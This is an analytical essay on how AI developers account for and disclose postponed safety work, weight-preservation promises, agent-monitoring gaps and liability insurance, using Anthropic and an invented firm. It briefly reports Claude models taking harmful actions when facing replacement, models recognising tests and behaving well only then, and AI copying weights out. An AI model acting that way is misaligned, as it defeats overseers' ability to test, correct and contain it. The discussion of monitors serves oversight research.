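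Anthropic classified the whole $1.2 billion as a current liability, which normally means one due within a year. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), citing the plaintiff authors' lawyers, reports that the final $450 million was due by 25 September 2027, almost fifteen months after the balance-sheet date, or 30 days after a qualifying funding event if that came first. The classification therefore also suggested to readers that Anthropic expected such an event within the year.

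The remaining lawsuits are at an earlier stage. Music publishers, Canadian authors and news publishers, and Reddit all have claims against Anthropic, and the company says it will defend itself vigorously. The prospectus describes the cases but gives no total for what they might cost. American rules allow a company that cannot estimate a possible loss to say so instead of giving a figure. The $1.5 billion settlement also leaves other copyright claims open. The *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC notice* to class members explains that the deal releases only past claims, and none about what the models produce.

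The case also shows how late a figure can appear in the accounts. A reader of the notes in early 2025 could have learned that authors were suing, but not that the suit would cost $1.5 billion. Those authors at least knew they had a claim. If nobody has shown awareness of a possible claim, an American company need not disclose it unless a claim is probable and a loss is reasonably possible. A developer that had privately discovered a flaw in its model could therefore often leave it out of the notes without breaking the rules.

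### Purchase commitments and the year ahead

American rules on purchase commitments suit the computing contracts fairly well. Under ASC 440-10, a company must describe a contract in its notes if the company cannot realistically cancel it, more than a year remains, and the parties negotiated it as part of financing the facilities that will supply the goods or services. The company must also give the fixed amount in total and for each of the next five years. Many data-centre contracts meet these conditions because the builder borrows against the customer's promise to pay. The Indian Express reported that, according to the draft prospectus, about 80% of Anthropic's commitments were non-cancellable or payable however much capacity it used.

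But a note does not record a loss when one of these contracts becomes unprofitable. Suppose Northfell must pay $4 billion for computing that it now expects to bring only $1 billion of benefit, and the supplier wants $3.5 billion to release it from the contract. Under IAS 37, Northfell immediately records the smaller of the two losses, which is the $3 billion from keeping the contract. American rules have no such general requirement for services. Northfell would usually record the cost as it received the computing, or when it ended the contract or stopped using the capacity. An American developer could therefore pass the balance-sheet test of solvency while holding a contract that would make it fail under international rules.

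Investors can make their own adjustment if the company publishes its payment schedule. The SEC abolished its requirement for a table of contractual obligations in 2020. Listed companies must now discuss their material cash requirements over the next twelve months and beyond, in whatever form they choose. Anthropic chose a table, which let outsiders estimate that its money would last until about the end of 2030 if growth stopped.

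The going-concern test covers a much shorter period. American managers must disclose substantial doubt when the company will probably be unable to meet obligations that fall due within one year of issuing the accounts. They first assess this without counting any plan that they have not fully put into effect. They may then count such a plan only if they will probably carry it out and it will probably work. If Northfell issued its accounts in February with $2 billion available and a $4 billion loan due in March, it would have to disclose the doubt even if it were discussing an extension with the bank.

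For accounts covering 2026 and issued on 1 March 2027, the American test would run to 1 March 2028, and the international test at least to 31 December 2027. Auditors are closing that gap through a revised standard, ISA 570, which the international auditing board published in 2025. For financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026, they will expect managers to look at least twelve months beyond the date they approve the accounts.

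Anthropic passes either version easily, because its cash and investments are more than three times what it has committed to pay by the end of September 2027. The possible shortage in 2030 is far outside the period, and defenders of the rules can reasonably say that it should be. A formal warning about a date four years away would rest on guesses about a company whose revenue grew by almost half in one quarter, and it might scare off lenders the company needed. thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt yields around 8.5%. At that yield, investors are already charging for a real chance of default, even though there is no going-concern warning.

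### The promise to preserve model weights

Most safety promises involve neither a lender nor a plaintiff. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, is an unusually specific example. It commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). Safety was one of the reasons, because in tests some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

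The closest American rule seems to be ASC 410-20, which covers asset retirement obligations such as dismantling a power station or cleaning up a mine. A company records the cost when it incurs the obligation, often decades before it pays. Suppose Northfell builds a cooling plant on rented land and must remove it in ten years. It estimates a 60% chance that removal will cost $40 million and a 40% chance that it will cost $90 million, so the expected cost is $60 million. It then discounts that sum at an interest rate that reflects its own credit risk. At 8.5%, roughly the yield on Anthropic's junior debt, Northfell would record a liability of $26.5 million, add the same amount to the recorded cost of the plant, and increase the liability by 8.5% a year until it reached $60 million.

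Under this method, a financially weaker company starts with a smaller liability, which is an odd result for anyone assessing solvency. If lenders thought Northfell risky enough to charge it 15%, it would record only $14.8 million for the same duty. Companies that apply IAS 37 usually leave their own credit risk out of the discount rate, and the November 2024 proposal would require them to. At 4%, with the same expected cost, the liability would be $40.5 million.

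Under ASC 410-20, a legal obligation can arise from a statute, a contract or promissory estoppel, the doctrine under which a court may enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it. FASB gives the example of a chief executive who announces at a press conference that the company will demolish a factory and restore the land when the factory closes. No law or contract requires this, but the announcement may have created a legal obligation, and the managers must find out whether it has. Anthropic's promise was also public and specific, and a researcher who planned years of work around an old Claude model might be able to show reliance.

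The rule still does not fit. It covers only tangible long-lived assets, such as buildings and machines, and weights are information. Anthropic can copy them from one disk to another and throw the first disk away without breaking its promise. The owner of a mine also has to spend money to retire it safely, whereas Anthropic has promised not to get rid of the weights. Under ASC 410-20, a company adds the retirement cost to the asset's value on the balance sheet, but the weights may not appear there.

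The promise also fails the test for loss contingencies in ASC 450. Next year's storage cost is the price of a service Anthropic will receive then, not a loss it has already incurred. Nobody has a claim against Anthropic while it keeps the weights, and if it deleted them, it is unclear who could sue or for how much.

The question is closer under IAS 37, although that standard would not apply to Anthropic, which reports under American rules. To create a constructive obligation, a promise must be specific enough for other people to validly expect the company to keep it. Anthropic's promise is specific, and the company has some practice of keeping it. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026), Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, on 5 January 2026. Anthropic has also already released the models, which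 is the event that triggers the duty. In this respect the promise is stronger than Northfell's plan to spend $300 million on research next year.

It is harder to say whether people can validly expect Anthropic to keep its word. In 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on those promises and that breaking them has made future trust harder. Each promise a company withdraws gives the public less reason to rely on the next one, which makes the next one less likely to count as an obligation under IAS 37.

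There may also be cases where Anthropic should break this promise. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines a model so dangerous that the company has to shut it down at once. Keeping the weights might be reckless if thieves could steal them or an AI could copy them out. A careful reader of the promise would probably not expect Anthropic to honour it in that case.

Even if there is a valid expectation, the storage bills are probably future operating costs, which IAS 37 excludes. Keeping a withdrawn model that nobody uses any more earns nothing, so the expense is arguably closer to a clean-up cost. But Anthropic may still study old models or bring them back, so the better reading is that it records no liability for storing them.

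The sum would be tiny anyway. Suppose each model fills ten terabytes, Anthropic keeps three copies, and storage costs $25 per terabyte per month. Storing one model would cost $9,000 a year, and storing fifty would cost $450,000. At a 5% discount rate, the present value of paying that bill forever is $9 million, or a little more than an hour of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If tight security made storage ten times as expensive, the total would still be about half a day's revenue. Accounting standards don't require companies to apply their rules to immaterial amounts.

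The book settlement passed every test because it concerned something Anthropic had already done to identifiable people and the parties had agreed on an amount. The preservation promise has at most the first of these features. It also lasts only as long as the company does, so it gives no assurance about what happens to the weights if Anthropic fails, which is the event that would most worry a reader of a solvency report.

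### What Regulation S-K adds

Facts that do not belong in a company's accounts may still belong elsewhere in its filings. The SEC's Regulation S-K sets out what companies must report outside the financial statements. Item 105 requires them to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. Item 303 requires managers to explain the company's results and to disclose known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on them.

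"Reasonably likely" is a lower standard than "more likely than not" but higher than "remote". Managers first consider whether a known uncertainty is reasonably likely to occur. If they cannot decide, they must assume that it will, and disclose it unless a material effect is not reasonably likely. This test can apply to unfinished safety work. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage and its revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. If a missing safety test were reasonably likely to delay a major release by three months, it would be very hard to argue that investors did not need to know.

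However, this reveals only the tests that a developer is willing to delay a launch for. Suppose that Northfell still has half of its cyberattack tests to do before launching a model that should earn $1 billion in its first quarter. If it delays the launch to finish them, it has a material uncertainty to report. If it skips them and launches on time, revenue arrives as planned, and it has much less to report unless its managers think an accident or a legal penalty is reasonably likely.

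Investors also have limited power to enforce Item 303. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that private investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, meaning silence that does not make any other statement misleading. They can still sue over omissions in the registration statement for a share offering. Once Anthropic files only routine reports, it will mostly be up to the SEC to act if the company says nothing about a known uncertainty.

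The SEC is reviewing these rules and aims to shorten them. In January 2026 it said it wanted Regulation S-K to produce material information without what Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* (2026) calls an avalanche of immaterial detail. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms* reports Atkins's complaint that commissioners expected risk factors to fill two or three pages when they extended the requirement to periodic reports in 2005. Anthropic's risk factors fill more than 90 pages. The SEC proposed changes to the executive pay rules on 13 November, but its reforms of the business, risk and governance requirements are still to come, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026).

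A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) explains that Atkins wants materiality to be the only standard. At present, many requirements in Regulation S-K apply whether or not the information is material, as the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) discusses. For instance, a 2010 law requires mine operators to report safety violations and deaths at their American mines, regardless of the size of the company's likely loss. This weakens the claim that such a safety report would be foreign to securities law.

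Another argument for existing rules is that shareholders who want more disclosure can ask for it. Under Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who meets certain conditions can have a proposal put to a vote at the company's expense, and such proposals often request a report. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule, partly because it believes the rule exceeds the agency's powers. If the rule is rescinded, shareholders' ability to make such requests would depend on state law and company documents. Anthropic's founders will control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so outside shareholders could not pass such a proposal on their own. A large minority vote would still be evidence that investors consider the information important.

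### Harm to people who own no shares

The main objection to relying on these rules is that they measure importance by the effect on the company and its investors. Suppose the accident with a 1-in-200 annual chance would cause $5 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is then $25 billion a year. Northfell's shareholders can lose no more than the $400 billion their shares are worth, so their expected loss is still $2 billion a year, and it would be the same if the damage were ten times greater. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the developer, investors have no financial reason to care how much larger it is, apart from any losses it causes them elsewhere.

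Defenders can answer that the accident is material to investors at $2 billion, so the company must disclose it, and anyone can read the disclosure without buying a share. Anthropic did warn that damages from a catastrophic incident might be uninsurable. The argument is a good answer to the charge that the rules hide such risks, but it is weaker on how much detail they make companies disclose. An investor may need to know only that a disaster is possible, while a neighbouring business or a government would want to know which safeguards are missing and when the developer will have them.

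Atkins would probably add that these other people should look to other laws. In a speech on 2 December 2025, quoted in PLI's *Chairman Atkins’ Speech*, he said that interest groups, politicians and at times the SEC itself had "weaponized" disclosure to advance social and political agendas far from the agency's mission. This is a coherent view of what the SEC should do, but it implies that securities rules are not designed to tell the public about dangers to the public, so they cannot be enough unless another law does that.

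Anthropic's legal form complicates the division between investors and everyone else. It is a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. An investor in such a company might reasonably consider its safety record important even when little money is at stake. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to give shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. But the company's board sets the standards for measuring progress, and the statement doesn't have to be audited by an outsider or published unless the company's own documents require it.

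The other common reply is that notes to the accounts cover whatever a company cannot estimate. The notes do cover lawsuits, such as the music publishers' claims, but ASC 450 applies to conditions that already exist on the balance-sheet date, and FASB excludes general business risks. An accident that has not happened is therefore not a loss contingency, however probable experts think it is. An unfunded promise to do safety research is also left out if it creates no obligation. For both, readers have to rely on risk factors and whatever else managers choose to disclose.

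International standard-setters have done more than American ones to show how existing rules can cover distant obligations. In November 2025 the International Accounting Standards Board published examples of how companies should report uncertainties, including one about a petrochemical company that must eventually dismantle its plants. The work is so far off that its discounted cost is immaterial, but the company still discloses the obligation because the eventual cost is high and might fall due early. The same reasoning could apply to a safety duty with a small recorded cost and serious consequences, provided that the duty already counts as an obligation.

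All of this applies only to a company that files reports. OpenAI still publishes neither accounts nor risk factors, so Regulation S-K does not help an investor or a neighbour who wants to know what it has postponed. Anthropic does file, but it disclosed its safety budget in a blog post instead. It reported that in one sample week in July, safety received 6% of the computing it devoted to AI research and development, and 12% of the computing for AI-driven research and development. The company could evidently produce the figures, and it was free to choose the week.

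## The view that postponed safety work should be reported as a debt

A developer can publish what share of its computing goes to safety without revealing which safety work it has left undone. In *Position*, their paper on AI safety debt, Wallich and Douglas (2026) propose that developers keep a register of this work, with a "debt card" for each gap between a system's safety approach and the one it needs. A developer could keep its register private, but if it published a version, investors and the public would learn what it had postponed and roughly what catching up would cost.

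The name comes from software engineering, where technical debt means shortcuts that get a program out sooner but make it more expensive to change later. The principal of a safety debt is the cost of doing the postponed work, and the interest is the extra cost that builds up until the work is done. The exposure is the harm that could happen before the developer finishes the work.

Wallich and Douglas give four reasons why a safety debt is harder to manage than messy code. A model's abilities and uses change unpredictably, so a safeguard that was good enough in March may not be in June. Closing a gap may mean solving an open scientific problem, whereas a programmer usually knows how to rewrite bad code. Most of the harm from waiting falls on third parties rather than on the company that decides to wait. Finally, adversaries and AI systems themselves may look for the gaps and exploit them.

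The first of these problems is probably getting worse. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If a safety test is good evidence only until the next major model, doubling the pace halves how long the test stays useful. A developer that kept the same testing staff would fall further behind each year, even if it cancelled no tests.

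Engineers already have methods for part of the problem. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, a July 2026 review, collected 34 guidelines for preventing, finding and reducing safety and security debt. Only eight concern safety and the other 26 concern security, which suggests that engineers know more about keeping attackers out of an AI system than about keeping the system from doing harm.

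### From chatbot to agent

A developer can take on a safety debt by turning a chatbot into an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The developer can contain a harm only by detecting it and responding before it is complete.

Suppose Northfell's monitoring program reviews chatbot conversations every 12 hours, and staff need another four hours to investigate and close an account. Someone who had obtained dangerous chemical advice would need at least a week to use it. Northfell can close the account within 16 hours, so it can truthfully say that its staff can stop serious misuse in time.

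Northfell then lets the same model operate its customers' computers, where the model can delete a database in two minutes. The company has not weakened any safeguard, and its old test results are still accurate, but its safety claim is now false. Faster staff would not fix this, because even if Northfell cut detection to five minutes and response to ten, the total would be fifteen minutes.

Northfell needs a program that checks each command before the agent runs it. Anthropic uses one for its own research agents, about 30,000 of which were working at any one time in August 2026. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the program blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or more than 21,000. A second system reviews records of the agents' work afterwards and sends about 50 urgent cases a week to people, according to Business Today's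 *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The containment rule still applies to any harmful action the first program misses, because only the slower review can then catch it.

An average response time can also mislead. Suppose a harm takes 20 minutes to occur, and detection and response together average 15. If one case in ten takes an hour, the developer will fail to contain one incident in ten, even though its average appears safe. A developer that relies on the rule should therefore report its slow cases as well as its average.

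Suppose a program to check commands would have cost Northfell $20 million before the agent's launch. Customers have since built products that the checks would interrupt, so it now costs $26 million. The principal is $20 million and the interest is $6 million. If there is a 1-in-5 chance each year of an accident that costs other people $400 million, the exposure is $80 million a year. Northfell may have earned far more than $6 million by launching early, so the delay could be profitable for the company even though it left everyone, taken together, worse off.

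### From a debt card to a line in a public report

A debt card links a safety claim to its evidence and to the developer's decisions about it. Northfell could divide its card into six entries.

| Entry | Northfell's internal card |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | Staff can stop serious misuse before it does lasting harm |
| Evidence | Timed tests on the chatbot in March |
| Gap | The agent can delete a database in two minutes, and nothing checks its commands first |
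| Exposure | A 1-in-5 chance each year of an accident costing others $400 million |
| Cost of closing the gap | $26 million if the current design works; $60 million if Northfell has to train a new monitoring model |
| Decision and owner | Keep selling the agent and add the checks by 30 June; Helen Brandt, head of preparedness |

The line in the public report could read: "Agent monitoring: tested for the chatbot only. Cost to complete, $26 million to $60 million. Due 30 June. Responsible: Helen Brandt." It leaves out the two-minute figure and the missing check because an attacker could use them to decide where to strike. It also leaves out the $400 million that customers might lose. That omission is harder to justify, because customers would want to know the amount and Northfell could publish it without helping an attacker. Neither disclosure would change Northfell's balance sheet, because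 the cost of future monitoring is not yet a liability under either set of accounting rules.

Naming Brandt gives outsiders someone to question if the checks are still missing after June. A job title alone would be less useful, as a dispute about OpenAI in August 2026 shows. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could pose catastrophic risks, and moved senior staff to other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each kind of risk reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Outsiders could not easily tell who had taken over each unfinished task. A public register would have required OpenAI to name the new person responsible for each one.

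### Debts with no creditor

Northfell's $4 billion bank loan is due in March, and the bank can sue if the company doesn't pay. Usually nobody can make a similar demand for a missing safeguard. A customer may be able to under a contract, or a regulator under a statute, but the people most exposed to an accident often don't know the safeguard is missing. Calling postponed safety work a "debt" therefore makes the arrangement sound fairer than it is, because a lender agrees to take a risk and charges interest for it, while the people exposed to Northfell's risk never agreed to it and receive nothing in return.

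The amount is also uncertain, and some gaps have no known repair. Suppose Northfell claims its model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Models can sometimes recognise a test, and there may be no reliable way to rule out that a model is behaving well only because it has recognised one. To cost the repair, Northfell would have to estimate the cost of a scientific discovery. To report the gap honestly, it would write "no known method" on its card and give the yearly cost of looking for one.

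Even then, a developer can often cap the cost, because it can close many gaps by withdrawing the product. If Northfell's agent earns $900 million a year, closing its gaps costs at most about that much a year in lost income, plus whatever Northfell owes customers for ending the service. This cap no longer applies once a developer has published a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

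Wallich and Douglas argue that their register would improve the treatment of uncertainty. A company can report an uncertain amount as a range, and even a wide range can be more useful than no figure. For example, repairing Northfell's monitor would cost between $26 million and $60 million, which is less than one year's exposure of $80 million, so a reader can conclude that Northfell should make the repair without knowing the exact cost. A range of $10 million to $10 billion would be much less useful for that decision, though it would still show that the company did not know how to solve the problem.

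Totals would be more misleading than single lines. If Northfell had looked hard and found forty gaps costing $900 million, while a rival had barely looked and found three costing $50 million, the rival would appear safer. Investors who read only the totals would punish the more careful company. A register is therefore better for following one developer's gaps over time than for ranking developers.

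A developer that measures its gaps against its own safety claims can also reduce or erase its debt by weakening those claims. Anthropic's safety framework shows how easily this can happen. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the lead author of the 2026 revision, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The author thought that some of the old requirements distorted safety work and was glad to unwind them. That may well have been right, but a public register would need to show whether a developer had repaid a debt by doing the work or cancelled it by withdrawing the promise.

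### Safety documents instead of amounts

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) also want developers to document their safety work, but do not ask them to put a price on it. Developers would record the capabilities they discover and the safety measures they take throughout development. For each major release, they would also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The proposal is modeled on aviation software, where the DO-178C standard requires companies to keep traceable records throughout a program's life so that authorities can audit them.

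A safety case avoids the problem of pricing unsolved science because it can state that a step in the argument lacks evidence. But it may be hundreds of pages long, and the unsupported step may be hard to find. A debt card would display that step prominently. The two work well together if each card refers to the part of the safety case it affects.

Kierans and colleagues argue that such records have legal force in the United States even if no statute requires them. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by operating without a working radio receiver, although this was common practice. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost because the tugboat lacked one. A court could similarly treat a voluntary standard for managing AI risk as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do, especially if the developer had publicly committed to following it.

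The same reasoning gives developers a motive to avoid writing debt cards. Northfell's card lists a repair cost of at most $60 million and an exposure of $80 million a year. After an accident, a plaintiff's lawyer could show the jury that the company had made the comparison from the tugboat case and had kept selling the agent. The lawyer would have a harder job if Northfell had never worked out the figures. Careful managers might respond by recording gaps vaguely or having lawyers review every card, which would make the register less useful to engineers.

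Kierans and colleagues think that good records reduce liability overall, and cite research in which judges, attorneys and insurers said that nuclear operators' governance documents could do so. This is plausible for a company that documents a gap and promptly fixes it. For a company that leaves the gap open, their better answer is a federal programme that would cap the liability of AI developers that certify their safety practices, much as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what American nuclear operators owe after an accident. Northfell would then have a reason to write honest cards. But as they acknowledge, a cap on liability does not reduce the danger. If the cap were $100 million and the accident cost $400 million, other people would bear the remaining $300 million.

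### What an auditor could check

An auditor could verify much of Northfell's card by running and timing the monitor, confirming that the tests date from March, and asking Brandt whether she has the budget and authority to finish by June. A year later, the auditor could compare the final cost with the published range. If Northfell's repairs kept costing more than the top of its ranges, readers would learn to distrust its estimates.

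Judging whether the evidence supports the safety claim is harder and takes technical expertise. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. An accountant could have confirmed that the survey took place and that the answers matched the report without noticing any of these problems.

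No auditor could confirm that a register is complete. Kierans and colleagues describe research that found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, people in charge of safety in Japan's nuclear industry practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while following formal procedures. A developer could likewise fill in a card for every gap it was willing to acknowledge and leave out the others. An auditor could make this harder by picking safety claims at random from the developer's publications and looking for the evidence behind each one, but would not find a gap that nobody had thought of. The auditor also could not test the 1-in-5 chance of an accident when no similar accidents had happened.

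Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from an audit. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's heavy redactions to METR's study of its pace made the study harder for others to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help rivals go faster. A developer could make the same argument about almost any debt card. An auditor with full access could at least state whether the redactions changed the overall impression readers would get.

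### How much computing goes to safety

Spending on safety work is easier to measure than gaps in it, and Anthropic has started to report some of that spending. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing. Safety received 6% of research computing in the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety here includes alignment (getting models to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

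The 6% share covers all research, including the research carried out by AI, for which the share is 12%. If AI-driven research used a quarter of all research computing, it would account for half of the safety computing, and safety's share of the remaining research would be 4%.

Soni reported that Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted computing as capabilities work when it helped safety and capabilities equally. Anthropic also warned that computing is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, since some safety research depends more on people than on machines. Both points are fair. A developer could double its safety staff with almost no change in the percentage.

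The percentage gives a rough dollar estimate. If all of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter had gone to research, and the July week was typical, safety would have received about $600 million, or about $300 million if only half had gone to research. Either is a large sum, but without a list of gaps nobody can tell whether it is enough to reduce Anthropic's safety debt or only to slow its growth.

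Comparisons between developers would need common definitions, because a company could truthfully report several different figures for the share of its computing used for safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log and classify every computing job, publish the totals (perhaps every two weeks) and have an outside auditor check them. Its sample disclosure assigns 64% of computing to research that improves capabilities, 4% to other research, 4% to misuse monitoring, 21% to serving customers and 7% to idle machines. If the other research is all safety work, the safety share is 4% of all computing, or 6% of research computing. Counting misuse monitoring as safety work too raises the share to 8% of all computing, or 11% of research and misuse monitoring combined.

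Northfell could also shrink the total. If it left out its failed training runs, its safety share would rise even though it had done no more safety work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the technical costs and computing involved in developing a system, because a narrow definition creates loopholes.

Dean and Larsen would have companies describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects classed as unrelated to capabilities, to discourage mislabelling. They want companies to report the figures in their safety frameworks under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and then as soon as possible in a place where misreporting brings real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all computing, the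 figures would be accurate enough to verify the change they want to check, a fall in capabilities research from 66% to 20%, but not to show whether safety research has risen from 4% to 5%.

OpenAI's experience shows why a percentage needs a definition and a deadline. In 2023 the company promised 20% of its computing power to a new team, Superalignment, which was to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Within a year, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for chips and that its computing power never came close to the promised 20%.

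OpenAI had not made clear how it would count the 20%. According to one of Fortune's sources, whose account Quartz repeated, it could have meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing each year, the team would have received 80 units over four years on the first reading and 20 on the second. A debt card would have required the company to choose one, set an amount for the first year and name the executive who had to deliver it. Researchers who were short of chips could then have cited that amount while the team still existed, and the public would not have had to wait for unnamed sources to learn about the shortfall.

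## The view that developers should prove they can pay

A register of postponed safety work can record what a repair would cost and who must finish it, but it doesn't set money aside. If Northfell went bankrupt in May, the command checks due on 30 June might never be built, and customers whose databases its agent had deleted would compete with lenders for its remaining assets. Some legal scholars and insurers therefore want developers to provide financial assurance, meaning money, insurance or a third party's guarantee that pays for a future duty even if the company fails. It can cover damages from a possible accident or work the company will certainly have to do eventually.

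### Why a company that cannot pay takes less care

A judgment-proof company bears only part of the cost of the risks it takes. Suppose a company worth W has a probability p of causing a loss L greater than W. The expected harm is pL. But as the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in Noema, the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected cost is pW, however large L becomes.

Calder, an invented developer much smaller than Northfell, is worth $10 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but Calder's expected cost is $100 million. It can buy one safeguard and then add a second to it.

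| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected harm avoided | Calder's own saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic monitoring | $40 million | Falls from 1% to 0.5% | $500 million | $50 million |
| Full containment | $200 million more | Falls from 0.5% to 0.1% | $400 million | $40 million |

Calder buys the monitoring, which saves it slightly more than it costs. It refuses the containment, which would prevent harm worth twice its cost, because nearly all of the benefit would go to other people.

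Compulsory insurance can change this decision, because an insurer that can see the safeguards will charge less when the risk falls. If Calder had to insure the $90 billion it could not pay from its own assets, containment would cut a fair premium by $360 million a year, and Calder would buy it. If the policy covered only $2 billion of that, the premium would fall by $8 million a year and Calder would still refuse. Containment would pay for itself only with at least $40 billion of cover.

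A small effect works in the other direction. If Calder paid $200 million for containment and had the accident anyway, the safeguard would have cost it nothing, because its victims would otherwise have taken that money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a study of whether insurers could make AI developers more careful, notes that this matters little for rare accidents. At a 0.5% chance of an accident, the effect is worth at most about $1 million to Calder.

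Evidence from other industries suggests that the problem is real. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring all oil and gas producers to post bonds against environmental damage. A 2019 study by the economist Judson Boomhower, which Trout cites, found that about 6% of producers left the market at once, mostly small firms with poor environmental records, and that water contamination fell sharply. The largest fifth of producers pumped as much as before, presumably because they could already pay for the damage they did. Whether a similar rule would change a frontier developer's behaviour therefore depends partly on how much the developer could pay.

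### A $20 billion liability, in 2025 and now

Trout tested whether developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Small developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and Anthropic and OpenAI might have survived only if investors had put in more money after the accident. These judgments use valuations from the first half of 2025, which are now far out of date. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives Anthropic's value at listing, and The State of AI gave OpenAI's most recent valuation as of June 2026.

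| Developer | Value in Trout's study | $20 billion as a share | Later value | $20 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $60 billion | 33% | About $2 trillion | 1% |
| OpenAI | $300 billion | 7% | $852 billion | 2% |

Anthropic could now pay $20 billion from its cash and investments and have more than 90% of them left. In early 2025, $20 billion was a far larger share of the company's value, and a liability equal to that share today would be about $670 billion. That is more than half of the $1.1 trillion combined surplus that Trout reports for American property and casualty insurers.

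Market value overstates what victims could collect, however. Anthropic could raise hundreds of billions of dollars by selling shares only if investors still wanted them after the accident, and its computing suppliers would have claims on the same cash. It probably becomes judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full, at damages somewhere in the hundreds of billions. OpenAI's threshold is harder to estimate because it has not published its cash balance. Alphabet could help pay Google DeepMind's damages, but a parent company is not automatically liable for its subsidiary.

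Even with the 2025 figures, Trout concluded, with some surprise, that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. Trout argues that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. The study gives more weight to the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that safety research benefits rivals who did not pay for it. An insurer that covered every leading developer could reduce some of these problems, since it would gain from research that made any of them safer. Trout has an interest in this proposal as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells this kind of insurance. But the finding about ability to pay weakens the usual case for the company's product.

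Trout would require only the few developers at the frontier to insure, only against named catastrophes, and for at least about $2 billion each. Unlike ordinary policies, these could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers also could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would do nothing to restrain the parent.

Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, but the market would probably fail much above $500 million. The government would therefore have to press developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, or make existing insurers share the risk. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, a little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That would not slow a large developer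 down, so, as with Calder, the benefit would have to come mostly from the insurer's inspections and its power to refuse cover.

### Weil's two ways to charge for catastrophe

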